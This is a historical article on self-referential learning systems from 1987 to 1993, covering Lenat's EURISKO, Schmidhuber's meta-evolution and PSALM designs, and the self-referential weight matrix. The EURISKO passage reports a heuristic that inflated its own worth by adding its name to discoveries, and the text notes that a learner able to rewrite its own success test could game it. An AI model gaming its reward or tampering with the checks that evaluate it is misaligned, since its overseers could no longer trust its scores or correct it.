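# Self-referential learning systems of 1987 to 1993: learners designed to improve their own learning

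## Learning algorithms, self-reference and the programs that came before 1987

A self-referential learner is a computer program or neural network that can change every adjustable part of itself, including the parts that make the changes. The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed several such designs between 1987 and 1993. The first appeared in his 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*. The thesis describes meta-evolution, in which programs that modify other programs also evolve, and the PSALM, which merges all these levels of modification into one. In 1993 Schmidhuber described a neural network that could read and rewrite its own connection strengths. The designs come up today in discussions of recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements make it better at improving itself further.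 The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that this process could lead to an "intelligence explosion".

### Learning algorithms and meta-levels

A learning algorithm is the procedure that changes a system's behaviour in the light of experience. Take a system with a single adjustable number, a weight *w*. It receives an input *x* and puts out *w* times *x*. Somebody supplies the correct answer *t*, and the learning algorithm nudges the weight:

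new *w* = *w* + η · (*t* − *w*·*x*) · *x*

Here η (eta), the learning rate, controls how much *w* changes at each step. Suppose *w* starts at 0.5, *x* is 2, the correct answer is 3 and η is 0.1. The output is 1, which is 2 too low, so *w* rises by 0.1 × 2 × 2, to 0.9. The next two outputs are 1.8 and 2.28, and the error shrinks by 40 per cent at each step.

Experience changes only the weight. A person chose the formula and the value of η. With η at 0.25, the system has the right answer after one step, but with η at 0.6, every correction overshoots so far that the error grows. A good value for one task may also be bad for another. If the input is 4 instead of 2, an η of 0.25 makes the error triple at each step. This gives some reason to let the system find η from experience too, or even find a better formula. Learning that changes the learning algorithm itself is called meta-learning, or learning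 to learn.

The obvious way to make a learner improve its own learning is to add a second procedure that raises the learning rate η while the error is falling and cuts it when the error grows. A layer that improves the layer below it is called a meta-level. But a person still chose the meta-level's own settings, such as how much to raise η and how sharply to cut it. A third layer could tune those settings but would add more of its own. However many layers are added, a person writes the top one, and nothing in the system can improve it.

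A self-referential learner replaces the tower of meta-levels with a single level, where the procedure that makes changes can also change itself. In the abstract of *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber wrote, "Of course we do not want to stop at the first meta-level!" and proposed feeding some initial strategies back onto themselves so that better ones could evolve. Humans still have to supply a fixed top-level rule, outside the learner's control, that decides which changes are kept. A learner that could rewrite its own test of success might change the test until it passed.

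Towers and self-referential learners both face the problem of credit assignment, which is deciding which earlier changes or actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. A nudge to the weight *w* can be judged immediately by the next error. A change to η can be judged only over a run of nudges, and a change to the procedure that sets η only over several such runs. If judging each change takes ten trials of the level below, a change three levels above the weight takes a thousand nudges to judge. By then other changes have intervened, and the task may have become easier or harder for unrelated reasons.

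### The tools available

Genetic algorithms, which John Holland developed at the University of Michigan in the 1960s and 1970s, use a very crude form of credit assignment. They keep a population of candidate solutions, each written as a string of symbols. The computer scores every candidate, and selection gives the better ones more offspring. Mutation changes occasional symbols at random. Crossover cuts two parents at the same place and swaps the ends, so that 110010 and 001111, cut in the middle, produce 110111 and 001010. Nobody has to work out why a candidate did well, because the method needs only the score. This is attractive when the candidates are whole programs, but it can require an enormous number of trials.

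A programming language is universal if, given enough time and memory, it can express any computation a computer can perform. Most general-purpose languages qualify. A learner that stores its learning algorithm as a program in such a language can in principle arrive at any learning algorithm, whereas the meta-level described above could only vary η. Lisp, the favourite language of artificial intelligence research at the time, made this fairly easy in practice. Lisp programs are lists and operate on lists, so one program can readily modify another. However, most of the programs the learner can reach do nothing useful, and some never stop. No general test can identify all the programs that never stop before they are run, so the learner has to limit running time.

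Gradient descent uses more information than a score. It uses a formula for the error to calculate how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. For the one-weight system, take the error to be ½(*t* − *w*·*x*)². Its slope with respect to *w* is −(*t* − *w*·*x*)·*x*, and a small step against the slope is the nudge given earlier. In a network with thousands of weights, the chain rule of calculus gives all the slopes in one backward sweep. But the error has to vary smoothly with whatever is being adjusted, and it does not vary smoothly with the text of a Lisp program.

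A neural network consists of units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs, apply a squashing function and pass on the result. In a recurrent network, some connections feed the activity at one step into the next: *h*ₖ = *f*(*W*·*h*ₖ₋₁ + *U*·*x*ₖ), where *h*ₖ is the activity at step *k*, *x*ₖ the input, *W* and *U* the tables of weights and *f* the squashing function. The activity acts as a memory, so the network can store intermediate results and use them later, much as a program does. Training the network by gradient descent involves tracing the error back through the steps, since the same weights act at each step. The error signal tends to fade over long gaps between cause and effect, which is an instance of the credit assignment problem.

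### EURISKO

The best-known attempt before 1987 to make a program improve its own methods was Eurisko, by Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University. He built it out of heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what to try next, rather than neural networks or gradients. Eurisko grew out of AM (for Automated Mathematician), Lenat's doctoral work of 1976. The journalist George Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics. By modifying and combining the concepts, it reached the natural numbers, multiplication and the primes. After about 200 discoveries, the share of worthwhile results fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets worked poorly for numbers, and that the program would have to develop new heuristics as it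 went along.

Lenat (1983) describes the successor, EURISKO. Every concept in it is a "unit", a record with named slots. The unit for an energy gun in a war game has slots for its weapon class, its damage and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A heuristic is also a unit, with slots for its conditions, actions and track record. Heuristics operate on units, so they can operate on heuristics, and Lenat kept no separate class of "metarules".

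In one of Lenat's examples, a heuristic labelled H12 had succeeded many times. Another heuristic recommended generalizing any operator with such a record, and a third did so by replacing an AND with an OR in H12's conditions. The new conditions marked the heuristic as relevant far more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than H12. EURISKO deleted it and generated several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against ever replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It followed each new rule only with some probability, recorded how each performed, and eventually kept the AND/OR rule and a variant of another.

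Lenat took about six years to get this far. At first each heuristic had two working slots, IF and THEN, filled with Lisp code that could run to more than a page. When heuristics modified these blocks of code, the results were repeatedly "terrible". Lenat then split the two slots into dozens of specialized ones. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, the same operations began to produce useful heuristics.

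EURISKO's most famous result came from Traveller, a war game in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the rules by hand, and EURISKO spent about 1,300 hours of computing time designing fleets, simulating battles between them and deriving design rules from the results. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, while nearly all the human entrants brought about 20 large ships with one huge gun each. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, and a different one won in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules. Lenat acknowledged that the program had found loopholes in the game and little that would apply to real naval design.

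EURISKO's results in other domains were more modest. In 500 hours on elementary mathematics, it considered about a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting, and produced 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, reports novel devices and design rules from three experiments in chip design. About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting in that domain. The most important result for self-reference was EURISKO's failure to revise its own control procedure successfully. Lenat had also stored this procedure as units so that the program could revise it, but he reports that the attempts "always resulted in bugs".

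EURISKO also had trouble assigning credit to its heuristics. One of the first it produced rose almost to the maximum worth, and Lenat could not at first see what was so good about it. The heuristic was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared. Because the rules had access to all of EURISKO's code, they would also have had access to any safeguard. Lenat eventually fenced off a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. EURISKO had been meant to treat all its rules alike, but its scores were meaningless without this fixed top level.

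### Why it worked, and how much of it was Lenat

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which Lenat published with John Seely Brown in 1984, is an unusually frank analysis. Lenat and Brown wrote that the later struggle to discover heuristics had made it clearer why AM had succeeded. AM altered short Lisp programs that tested whether something belonged to a concept, rather than manipulating mathematical ideas themselves. Replacing "set" with "list" in the test for a set of sets, for example, gives a sensible new concept. Lisp has mathematical roots, so small edits to its short programs tend to mean something mathematically. Small edits to heuristics written in Lisp were less likely to be meaningful, and Lenat introduced the dozens of slots to make them so. On this account, much of the intelligence lay in the notation, which people had designed. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper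 on open-ended discovery, draws the lesson that an observer's impression of novelty is weak evidence, and that one should remove parts of a system and measure what is lost. The closest Lenat's 1983 paper comes to such a test is a remark, without figures, that simulated evolution hardly progressed under random mutation but went quickly under heuristic guidance.

Lenat went through EURISKO's output after every 12 hours or so of machine time, deleting heuristics that seemed invalid or undesirable and rewarding those that Lenat "understood and liked". Lenat credited the 1981 victory about 60 per cent to Lenat and 40 per cent to EURISKO, and added that neither could have won alone. Simulated battles scored the fleets automatically, so the program needed little help judging them. It needed more help with heuristics. Lenat observed that testing a heuristic takes roughly ten times the effort of testing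 an ordinary concept, since it may require creating and testing a dozen concepts, and Lenat stepped in each morning to make these slower judgements. I would not put much weight on the 60/40 figure, which is one participant's guess, but the division of labour behind it seems clear enough.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM, Lenat's earlier program, as their example of impressive software whose techniques remain obscure. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed.

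For decades outsiders could not check EURISKO either, because Lenat did not release the code. In November 2023, after Lenat's death, a programmer who goes by White_Flame found it in a public archive of old Stanford files. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public archives* that another user has since run it "with almost no changes". This shows that a working program existed, but not what it would have achieved without Lenat's morning visits.

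The closest thing to an independent test at the time was CYRANO, a reimplementation of EURISKO by Kenneth Haase at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Haase had spent some hours with the original and built a prototype that copied most of its control structure and representation (*Discovery Systems*, 1986). The prototype matched about half of AM's reported performance, which lends some support to Lenat's account of AM but very little to the claims about heuristics that improve heuristics. Haase thought Lenat and Brown had only partly explained AM's results. Multiplication was a single edit away from AM's starting point, so an exhaustive search would have found it, but they still needed to explain how the program built new concepts on top of earlier ones.

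Haase's answer was to require closure, meaning that whatever a discovery program produces must be usable as input to the procedure that produced it. AM had broken this rule in its most celebrated step, from collections of objects to numbers. The heuristic responsible could recognize only a few built-in kinds of pattern and could not work on numbers, so it was useful only once. CYRANO enforced closure by expressing all its concepts in one common form, and Haase also meant it to analyse and modify its own heuristics. It was still unfinished when Haase (1987) described its progress in a second paper, *Discovery Systems*.

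In his thesis of the same year, Schmidhuber names EURISKO and CYRANO as sources for the first of his two approaches. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), he objected that EURISKO depended on its user to interpret the output and prune bad heuristics by hand, and had no credit assignment mechanism that could run on its own.

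## The 1987 thesis: evolving the methods that evolve programs

### The Prolog project

Schmidhuber came to self-improvement through genetic algorithms, which don't need a user to prune candidates by hand. As a student in Munich, he wrote a genetic algorithm in Prolog with D. Dickmanns and A. Winklhofer for an advanced practical course. It evolved programs for simple tasks. Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, dates their report to 1986, whereas Langdon, in *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for D Dickmanns*, gives 1987. The work may have run from one year into the next.

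A Prolog program consists of separate facts and rules, called clauses. Two clauses are enough to find the last item of a list. The first covers a list with only one item, which is also the last. The second covers longer lists by removing the first item and finding the last item of the rest. Prolog repeats the second clause until one item remains. Prolog programs can also treat clauses as data and, like Lisp programs, build new programs from pieces of old ones.

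Genetic algorithms of the time usually worked on strings of one fixed length, but the Munich project let its programs vary in length. Suppose one parent has three clauses and the other has five. Crossover cuts the first parent after its first clause and the second after its fourth, then swaps the ends, producing one child with two clauses and another with six. Variable length is useful because nobody knows beforehand how long a solution will be.

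Researchers now call this approach genetic programming, a name that the computer scientist John Koza popularized in the early 1990s. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, describes the project report as probably the first paper on evolving programs of unlimited size in a universal language. Nichael Cramer had already evolved programs in 1985, but they were small and written in a more restricted language.

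The project's mutation and crossover operators stayed fixed, and such operators edit programs clumsily. Suppose a child program inherits only the second of the two clauses for finding the last item in a list. It strips the list down to nothing and fails every test, so it scores the same as nonsense even though it contains half of a correct program. A human programmer would keep the two clauses together, or change one part of a working clause and test it again. These habits are procedures, so a computer can store them as programs and try to evolve them too. Schmidhuber recalled in 1994 that the wish to improve on the "trivial" operators led to the first design in the thesis.

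### Meta-evolution

*Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* is dated 14 May 1987 and is 62 pages long. mediaTUM, the university's online library, lists it as a diploma thesis in English. This account is based on the thesis's abstract and Schmidhuber's later recollections.

The thesis starts from the claim that no small set of algorithms can capture learning. A capable learner needs many strategies, each suited to particular circumstances, and must know when to use each. Schmidhuber thought these strategies and their conditions were too complex to write down one by one, so the system would have to learn them. It should therefore treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies it uses to solve it. Improving a strategy is also a problem, so the system should also improve the strategies it uses for that.

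Meta-evolution applies this reasoning to genetic programming. The computer keeps several pools of programs. It runs each program in the first pool on the task and scores how well it does.

The programs in the second pool take one or more programs from the first pool as input and output a new one. Ordinary crossover could be one of these programs. Another might copy a successful program and change a single number in its last clause. A program in the second pool never works on the task itself, and its reward comes from the scores of the task programs it produces.

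Programs in the third pool likewise take modifiers from the second as input and output new ones, and they are rewarded if the new modifiers produce better task programs. A fourth pool can modify the third, and so on. Schmidhuber describes a hierarchy that grows as the system runs and could in principle grow for ever. Any run on a real computer would have a topmost pool, though, and a fixed operator would have to produce its members. The obvious choice is random mutation and crossover, which the scheme was meant to replace.

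Schmidhuber's 1994 description gives only the general principle that each pool earns its reward from performance further down. For illustration, one could write the scores like this, with *p* for a task program, *m* for a modifier and *M* for a modifier of modifiers:

*s*₁(*p*) = average result of *p* in 20 runs of the task

*s*₂(*m*) = share of 20 altered programs *m*(*p*) that score higher than their originals *p*

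*s*₃(*M*) = average of *s*₂(*M*(*m*)) − *s*₂(*m*) over 20 modifiers *m*

Judging one task program takes 20 runs of the task. Judging a modifier takes 20 new task programs with 20 runs each, or 400 runs. Judging a single program in the third pool takes 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 runs, even if the computer already has the scores of all the originals. If one run lasts a tenth of a second, those 8,000 runs take about 13 minutes. A third pool with 50 members would need 11 hours for each generation, and a fourth pool of the same size would need more than nine days.

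The 8,000 runs also test 400 new task programs and 20 new modifiers, some of which may be worth keeping. A good modifier can also eventually save as many runs as it took to find. Suppose crossover improves a task program once in 1,000 attempts, and a better modifier does so once in 100. The better modifier saves 900 attempts, or 18,000 runs of the task, per improvement.

It is hard to tell which modifier is better. In a test with 20 altered programs, the good modifier has an 82 per cent chance of producing no improvement, and crossover has a 98 per cent chance, so the two will usually tie at zero. With 300 altered programs, the good modifier would produce three improvements on average and crossover 0.3, which begins to show the difference, but the test then takes 6,000 runs. If the computer has to test 100 modifiers to find the good one, it needs 600,000 runs, and using that modifier saves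 as many only after about 33 improvements. On these assumptions, the figure of 8,000 runs for a third-pool program is far too low. Meta-evolution would therefore suit a long series of related tasks much better than a single task, and each extra pool would need a longer series to justify it.

Scores in the upper pools also go out of date. A modifier that makes sweeping changes may do well while task programs are still poor, but the same changes will break programs that mostly work. A third-pool program that was rewarded for making modifiers change more at once may still have a high score when the second pool needs modifiers that make smaller changes.

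Evolving a single level above a learner was much more manageable. Chalmers's *The Evolution of Learning* describes an experiment at Indiana University with single-layer neural networks. A genetic algorithm evolved strings that encoded rules for changing a network's weights, favouring strings whose networks learned well in a variety of environments. One of the rules that evolved was the delta rule, the formula used earlier to nudge a single weight. Chalmers kept the genetic algorithm itself fixed and searched only fairly simple rules, whereas meta-evolution would have had to search the space of all programs at several levels at once.

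### SALMs and PSALMs

Schmidhuber was not satisfied with the hierarchy either. In 1994 he wrote that creating explicit meta-levels and meta-meta-levels had "seemed unnatural". One problem is that a hierarchy with separate pools would have to discover the same method separately in each pool. For example, if "copy something that works and change one part" is a good method for altering task programs, it is probably a good method for altering modifiers too, since modifiers are also programs.

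The second design puts everything into one language. Schmidhuber called such systems self-referential associating learning mechanisms, or SALMs, and the prototypical version a PSALM. In the abstract of *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, he set out two requirements for a system to learn how to learn. It must start with a representation of itself that lets it inspect and manipulate all its relevant parts. It also needs some evolutionary pressure to organize itself in a way that makes sense in its environment.

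For this approach Schmidhuber drew on neural and associative networks, in which activating one item activates others linked to it, and on genetic algorithms. A small table of associations can show how such a system might do without separate levels. It is an invented example and much simpler than a real language:

1. Food is on the left → turn left.
2. A reward has just arrived → strengthen the entry that acted last.
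3. An entry that changes other entries has brought no reward lately → copy it and alter one part of the copy.

Entry 1 is ordinary behaviour. Entry 2 is a learning algorithm because it changes behaviour based on experience. Entry 3 performs meta-learning because it can change entry 2. All three have the same form and sit in the same table. Because entry 3 changes other entries, it meets its own condition and can produce an altered copy of itself. The levels of meta-evolution are now only roles that an entry may play. Such a language extends itself if it can also name a useful combination of entries and use that name as a single new instruction.

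In 2020 Schmidhuber described PSALMs as a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries to maximize its reward without being given the correct answers. Such a system faces the credit assignment problem of working out which actions led to the reward. Langdon's keywords for the thesis include "bucket brigade", Holland's method for distributing reward among rules. Each rule has a strength and, when it acts, passes part of that strength to the rule that acted just before it. The last rule in the chain receives the external reward.

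In a simple example, three rules, A, B and C, always act in that order. Each starts with a strength of 100 and gives up a tenth of its strength when it acts, and C then receives a reward of 50. After the first round C has 140, while A and B still have 100 because each received as much as it gave up. In the second round C gives B 14 instead of 10, and B rises to 104. A first gains in the third round, by just 0.4. Over many rounds, all three approach a strength of 500, at which each rule gives up 50 and receives 50. The reward eventually reaches the early rules without anyone tracing the whole chain.

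This works for a chain of actions that occurs repeatedly, but self-modification seldom has that form. Suppose that a fourth rule, D, rewrote B a thousand steps ago, and that the new B is much better than the old one. B now gains more strength in every round, but it passes strength back to A, which acts just before it. D receives nothing because it acted only once, long ago, so the system cannot detect whether D is good at rewriting rules. And if the entries can alter strengths directly, one of them might raise its own, much as one of EURISKO's heuristics had done.

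Schmidhuber conceded in 1994 that the thesis had provided "no convincing global credit assignment strategy" for the single-level design. The word "global" matters because the bucket brigade is a local strategy. Meta-evolution had at least the outline of a global strategy, in which a modifier's pool determined which results counted towards its score. Merging the levels made the design simpler and more general but removed this way of assigning credit.

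A later line of work, which the American computer scientist Lee Spector named autoconstructive evolution, avoids both the separate pools and the bookkeeping. Each program constructs its own offspring, so it carries its method of variation with it. A bad method produces poor descendants and disappears with them. Preliminary evidence suggests that the way programs produce offspring changes considerably as they evolve. However, a method's quality shows only over whole lines of descent, so selection for better methods is slow, and a good method can die out because it happened to be in a poor program.

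In the thesis, Schmidhuber also connected the designs with the psychologist Jean Piaget's model of equilibration, in which a child fits new experiences into existing patterns of thought and revises the patterns when the fit is poor. He drew on von Weizsäcker's concept of pragmatic information, which is roughly information measured by its effect on the recipient. He compared learning how to learn with geometric fractals, presumably because a fractal repeats one pattern at every scale. These connections help explain his aims, but they do not supply the missing rule for assigning credit.

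### What ran in 1987

The Prolog project ran on simple tasks with fixed operators. For the thesis, Schmidhuber implemented what the abstract calls "a simple self-referential and self-extending language". He put the language under pressure to organize itself and obtained "a few empirical results", but said they were not suited to showing concrete cases of self-reference.

The language is self-referential in that its programs could inspect and change parts of the system, including the parts responsible for change. The experiments produced no cases of self-reference, which would have required a program that used this ability to some purpose, for example by altering the system's way of learning so that it learned better. A random program that overwrites a piece of itself refers to itself only trivially. Schmidhuber probably had this distinction in mind when he wrote of "semantic self-reference".

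His explanation was that the computers of the time were clearly too weak to make semantic self-reference likely within a reasonable time. A rough calculation partly supports him. Suppose a useful self-modifying routine needs ten particular instructions in a row, in a language with 20 instructions. A random sequence of ten then has about one chance in 10 trillion of being right. At 1,000 attempts a second, the expected wait is more than 300 years. On a machine 100,000 times as fast, it is little more than a day.

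Even the faster machine would soon reach its limit. Each additional instruction multiplies the search time by 20, so finding a routine of 12 instructions would take it more than a year, and one of 13 about 26 years. A speed-up of 100,000 adds fewer than four instructions to what blind search can find in a given time. Evolution can do much better than blind search, but only if half-finished routines earn some reward. Credit assignment therefore looks like the more basic obstacle. By 1994 Schmidhuber had a new credit rule, and small experiments with it took about half a day on a workstation. That workstation was also much faster than the machines of 1987, so the experiments do not show how much of the earlier difficulty was due to hardware.

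The evidence that anyone ran meta-evolution is weaker. In the abstract, Schmidhuber mentions an implementation only for the second approach. In 1994 he called meta-evolution an "algorithmic scheme" and gave no task, pool size or result for it. In 2020 he wrote that the thesis had "applied such GP [genetic programming] to itself", and that there had been a meta-level, a meta-meta-level and a meta-meta-meta-level. This description fits a design on paper as well as it fits an experiment, and he reported no results there either. It seems safest to treat meta-evolution as a proposal, given how much computing time even three pools would have needed on a computer of the period.

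Schmidhuber acknowledged at the end of the 1987 abstract that the thesis had "inspiring character" rather than offering practical guidance to universal learning.

### Schmidhuber's later judgements

Schmidhuber's 1994 report, which he revised in January 1995, is the most critical of his later accounts. In a footnote, he faulted earlier attempts at self-referential learning, including EURISKO, because either essential parts of the system could not be modified or there was no convincing global way to assign credit. His own PSALM did better than EURISKO on the first point, at least as a design, but he acknowledged in the main text that it failed on the second.

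In the same footnote, he declined to call a system self-referential if it merely uses one fixed learning algorithm to adjust the parameters of another, as when a genetic algorithm tunes a neural network's learning rate. He wrote that the additional level "typically just defers the credit assignment problem". He did not apply this criticism to meta-evolution, whose upper levels consist of evolving programs, but much of it seems to apply there too, because the topmost pool still relies on a fixed operator.

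By 1995 Schmidhuber was also dissatisfied with genetic programming itself. In the revised report he contrasted "smart" search strategies, which a system develops for itself, with "dumb" ones such as random mutation and crossover. He argued that crossover had itself evolved in biology because it was useful, and that a learning system should likewise be able to discover more directed ways of changing itself. The same complaint had led from the Prolog project to meta-evolution, but he no longer proposed to answer it by stacking genetic algorithms on top of one another. Langdon's *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for Jurgen Schmidhuber* lists a 1995 workshop paper titled *Beyond "Genetic Programming"*.

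Schmidhuber takes a more confident tone in his 2020 retrospective. He presents the thesis as the start of a long series of publications on metalearning, and PSALMs as "a first kind of meta-RL", that is, reinforcement learning that also learns how to learn. In the section on the thesis, he does not mention the weak machines, the lack of demonstrated self-reference or the missing credit strategy. Schmidhuber (2017) had gone further in earlier slides, calling the thesis the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI".

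The thesis can fairly be judged by the definition of "true metalearning" in the 2020 account. According to Schmidhuber, the initial learning algorithm must be a program in a universal language, with instructions that can change the program itself in any computable way. A surrounding framework must then ensure that only useful changes survive. He explicitly excluded systems that only learn settings such as mutation rates. The thesis contained the idea of the first requirement and a simple language that partly met it. In 1994, he found its treatment of the second requirement unconvincing. "Concrete design" is therefore a generous description of the PSALM, and the original abstract made more modest claims.

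Other researchers have sometimes credited the thesis with the wrong invention. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020), a widely used survey, dates the first appearance of meta-learning in the literature to 1987. It explains self-referential learning as training neural networks that receive their own weights as inputs and predict updates for them. But in the thesis abstract, Schmidhuber describes a self-extending language and mentions neural networks only as one of several sources of ideas. The dating is also debatable, since EURISKO was already producing heuristics about heuristics in 1983. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the thesis more accurately, saying that evolution acts on both the candidate solutions and the procedures that generate them. Schmidhuber presented the network that reads and updates its own weights five years after the thesis, in a technical report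 of November 1992, and trained it by gradient descent instead of evolution.

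## The 1993 self-referential weight matrix: how a network reads and changes its own weights

The network that rewrites its own weights developed from a 1991 pair of networks in which one changes the weights of the other. Weights that change while a network processes an input sequence are called fast weights. The German neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg drew attention to them in 1981. In his 2020 retrospective, Schmidhuber dates his first report on fast weights to March 1991 and says that its new contribution was training the whole system by gradient descent.

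### Fast weights in 1991

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, describes a slow network, S, and a fast network, F. Neither has recurrent connections, so no activity carries over from one step to the next. Both networks receive an input at each step. F computes the answer, and then the outputs of S change F's weights. In the experiments, each fast weight *w* followed this rule, where *s* is the change that S puts out for that weight:

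new *w* = *f*(*w* + *s*), with *f*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(*z* − 0.5)))

The squashing function *f* keeps the weight between 0 and 1. It also pulls the weight towards 0 or 1, which makes it useful as a switch.

Klaus Bergner, a student in Munich, ran two experiments with the design. In the first, the networks received a random stream of the events A, B and C. F had to turn its output on whenever B occurred for the first time since the last A, and keep it off otherwise. The right response to B therefore depended on earlier events, perhaps many steps back. F had three inputs, one output and only three weights.

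One solution is to use the weight from the B input to the output as the memory. When A occurs, S puts out +1 for this weight, which rises from near 0 to about 0.993. When C occurs, S puts out 0, and *f* holds the weight there however many Cs follow. When B occurs, F's output equals the weight, so the output is on. S then puts out −1, the weight drops to about 0.006, and a second B produces no response. The system learned the task within 300 time steps. In the other experiment, it learned within 6,000 steps to remember which of three parking slots held a car while random signals came in.

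A recurrent network needs at least one unit to store a memory. Networks usually have far more weights than units, so the 1992 journal article *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* suggests that fast weights could store short-term information more efficiently.

The simplest version of S has one output for every weight in F. If F has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, S needs 10,000 outputs. Schmidhuber also tried a version in which S has one output for each unit where a connection in F starts and one for each unit where a connection ends. Multiplying the outputs for a connection's two units gives the change to its weight, so S needs only 200 outputs. The first task took up to 800 steps with this version. Networks developed much later rely on the same kind of multiplication.

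In the 1991 design, S could not change its own weights, so the design was not self-referential. In Bergner's first experiment, the weights of S encoded the rule "store at A, erase at B". Only gradient descent, which a person had programmed, could change that rule. Adding a third network to adjust S would not have helped. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* that the network at the top of such a hierarchy always has a fixed weight matrix, the table of connection strengths that determines what it computes.

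### The parts of the 1993 network

Schmidhuber next combined the slow network and the fast network into a single network. He published the design in three conference papers in 1993, with essentially the same equations, and named it in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*. A self-referential weight matrix changes all of its own entries while the network runs.

The starting point is an ordinary recurrent network. Every input unit has a connection to every non-input unit, and every non-input unit has a connection to every non-input unit, including itself. With *n*ᵢ input units and *n*ᵧ non-input units, there are (*n*ᵢ + *n*ᵧ) × *n*ᵧ connections. The activity of non-input unit *k*, with activation function *f*, follows the recurrent rule given earlier, except that the weights now also depend on time:

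*y*ₖ(*t*) = *f*( Σₗ *w*ₖₗ(*t*−1) · *u*ₗ(*t*−1) )

Here *u*ₗ is the activity of unit *l*, which may be an input or non-input unit, and *w*ₖₗ is the weight of the connection from *l* to *k*. Four additions let the network change its weights.

**Eval inputs.** In conventional training, the error goes to a procedure outside the network. Here it also comes back as an input. Each ordinary output *o* has an eval unit, which carries the difference between the correct answer *d* and the output one step later:

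eval(*t*+1) = *d*(*t*) − *o*(*t*), or 0 if there is no correct answer for that step

The network needs this signal to base weight changes on its mistakes. But a zero can mean either that the output was right or that nobody supplied an answer. If the difference matters for a task, the ordinary inputs have to show which is meant.

Every connection has an address, which is its number written in binary. In a network with 460 connections, connection 300 has the address 100101100. Numbering *n* connections takes log₂ *n* bits, rounded up to a whole number.

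**Analysing units and the val input.** The analysing units are non-input units, one for each bit of an address. Together their activities, ana(*t*), indicate which weight to read. The val unit is an input that receives the value of that weight at the next step:

val(*t*+1) = Σᵢⱼ *g*(‖ana(*t*) − adr(*w*ᵢⱼ)‖²) · *w*ᵢⱼ(*t*)

The expression between the double bars is the distance between the activities and a connection's address. The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding bits, so it is 1 for addresses that differ in one bit and 2 for addresses that differ in two. The closeness function *g* turns the squared distance into a number between 0 and 1, which is 1 at distance 0 and falls steeply to almost 0 as the distance grows. val is a sum over all the weights, but all except one contribute almost nothing.

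**Modifying units and the delta output.** A second set of units, mod(*t*), holds the address of the weight to change, and a single delta unit, Δ(*t*), gives the size of the change:

*w*ᵢⱼ(*t*+1) = *w*ᵢⱼ(*t*) + Δ(*t*) · *g*(‖adr(*w*ᵢⱼ) − mod(*t*)‖²)

Delta can be positive or negative. Because the network has separate addresses for reading and writing, it can read one weight and change another in the same step.

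Reading a weight also helps the network change it, because the write equation adds to the old value instead of replacing it. To change a weight from 0.7 to exactly 0.2, the network must output a delta of −0.5. It needs the old value to calculate that delta, and it can get this value by reading the weight.

The *g* function has to be smooth because gradient descent sets the starting weights. A conventional computer's memory has no such requirement, so it can use whole-number addresses and fetch the contents of, for example, address 300.

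### A network with 460 weights

The smallest useful case has one ordinary input, one ordinary output and no hidden units (non-input units with no special role). The eval and val units bring the number of inputs to three. Each extra address bit adds units whose connections also need addresses. With 8 bits, there would be 8 analysing units, 8 modifying units, the delta unit and the output, or 18 non-input units. That makes (3 + 18) × 18 = 378 connections, but 8 bits can distinguish only 256. With 9 bits, there are 20 non-input units and (3 + 20) × 20 = 460 connections, which fit within the 512 addresses.

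| Units | Number | Weights leading into them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input, eval and val | 3 | 0 |
| Ordinary output | 1 | 23 |
| Analysing units | 9 | 207 |
| Modifying units | 9 | 207 |
| Delta unit | 1 | 23 |
| Total | 23 | 460 |

In this tiny network, 437 of the 460 weights lead to the units used to read and change weights. The share falls quickly in larger networks. A network with 100 hidden units has 17,820 weights, which 15 bits can address. One with 1,000 hidden units has about 1.09 million weights and needs 21 bits, so only 42 of its 1,044 non-input units hold addresses.

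For example, suppose that *g*(*z*) = exp(−10*z*), where *z* is the squared distance, that the modifying units hold exactly 100101100, and that delta is 0.5. This is the address of connection 300, so its distance is 0, *g* is 1, and its weight rises by 0.5. The address of connection 301, 100101101, differs in one bit, so *g* is exp(−10), or about 0.000045, and the weight rises by about 0.00002. A weight two bits away changes by about a billionth. Each connection has at most nine neighbours at a distance of one bit, so even if the network raised all nine by 0.5, the connection's own weight would change by only about 0.0002.

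Real units seldom produce exact zeros and ones. If each modifying unit is off by 0.1, giving activities of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0, the squared distance to connection 300 is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Then *g* is about 0.41, and the weight rises by 0.2 instead of 0.5. If eight units are exact and the last is at 0.5, connections 300 and 301 are equally close and both weights rise by about 0.04. If all nine are at 0.5, every address is too far away for any weight to change noticeably. The network's deltas therefore have little effect unless the modifying units' activities are fairly close to 0 or 1.

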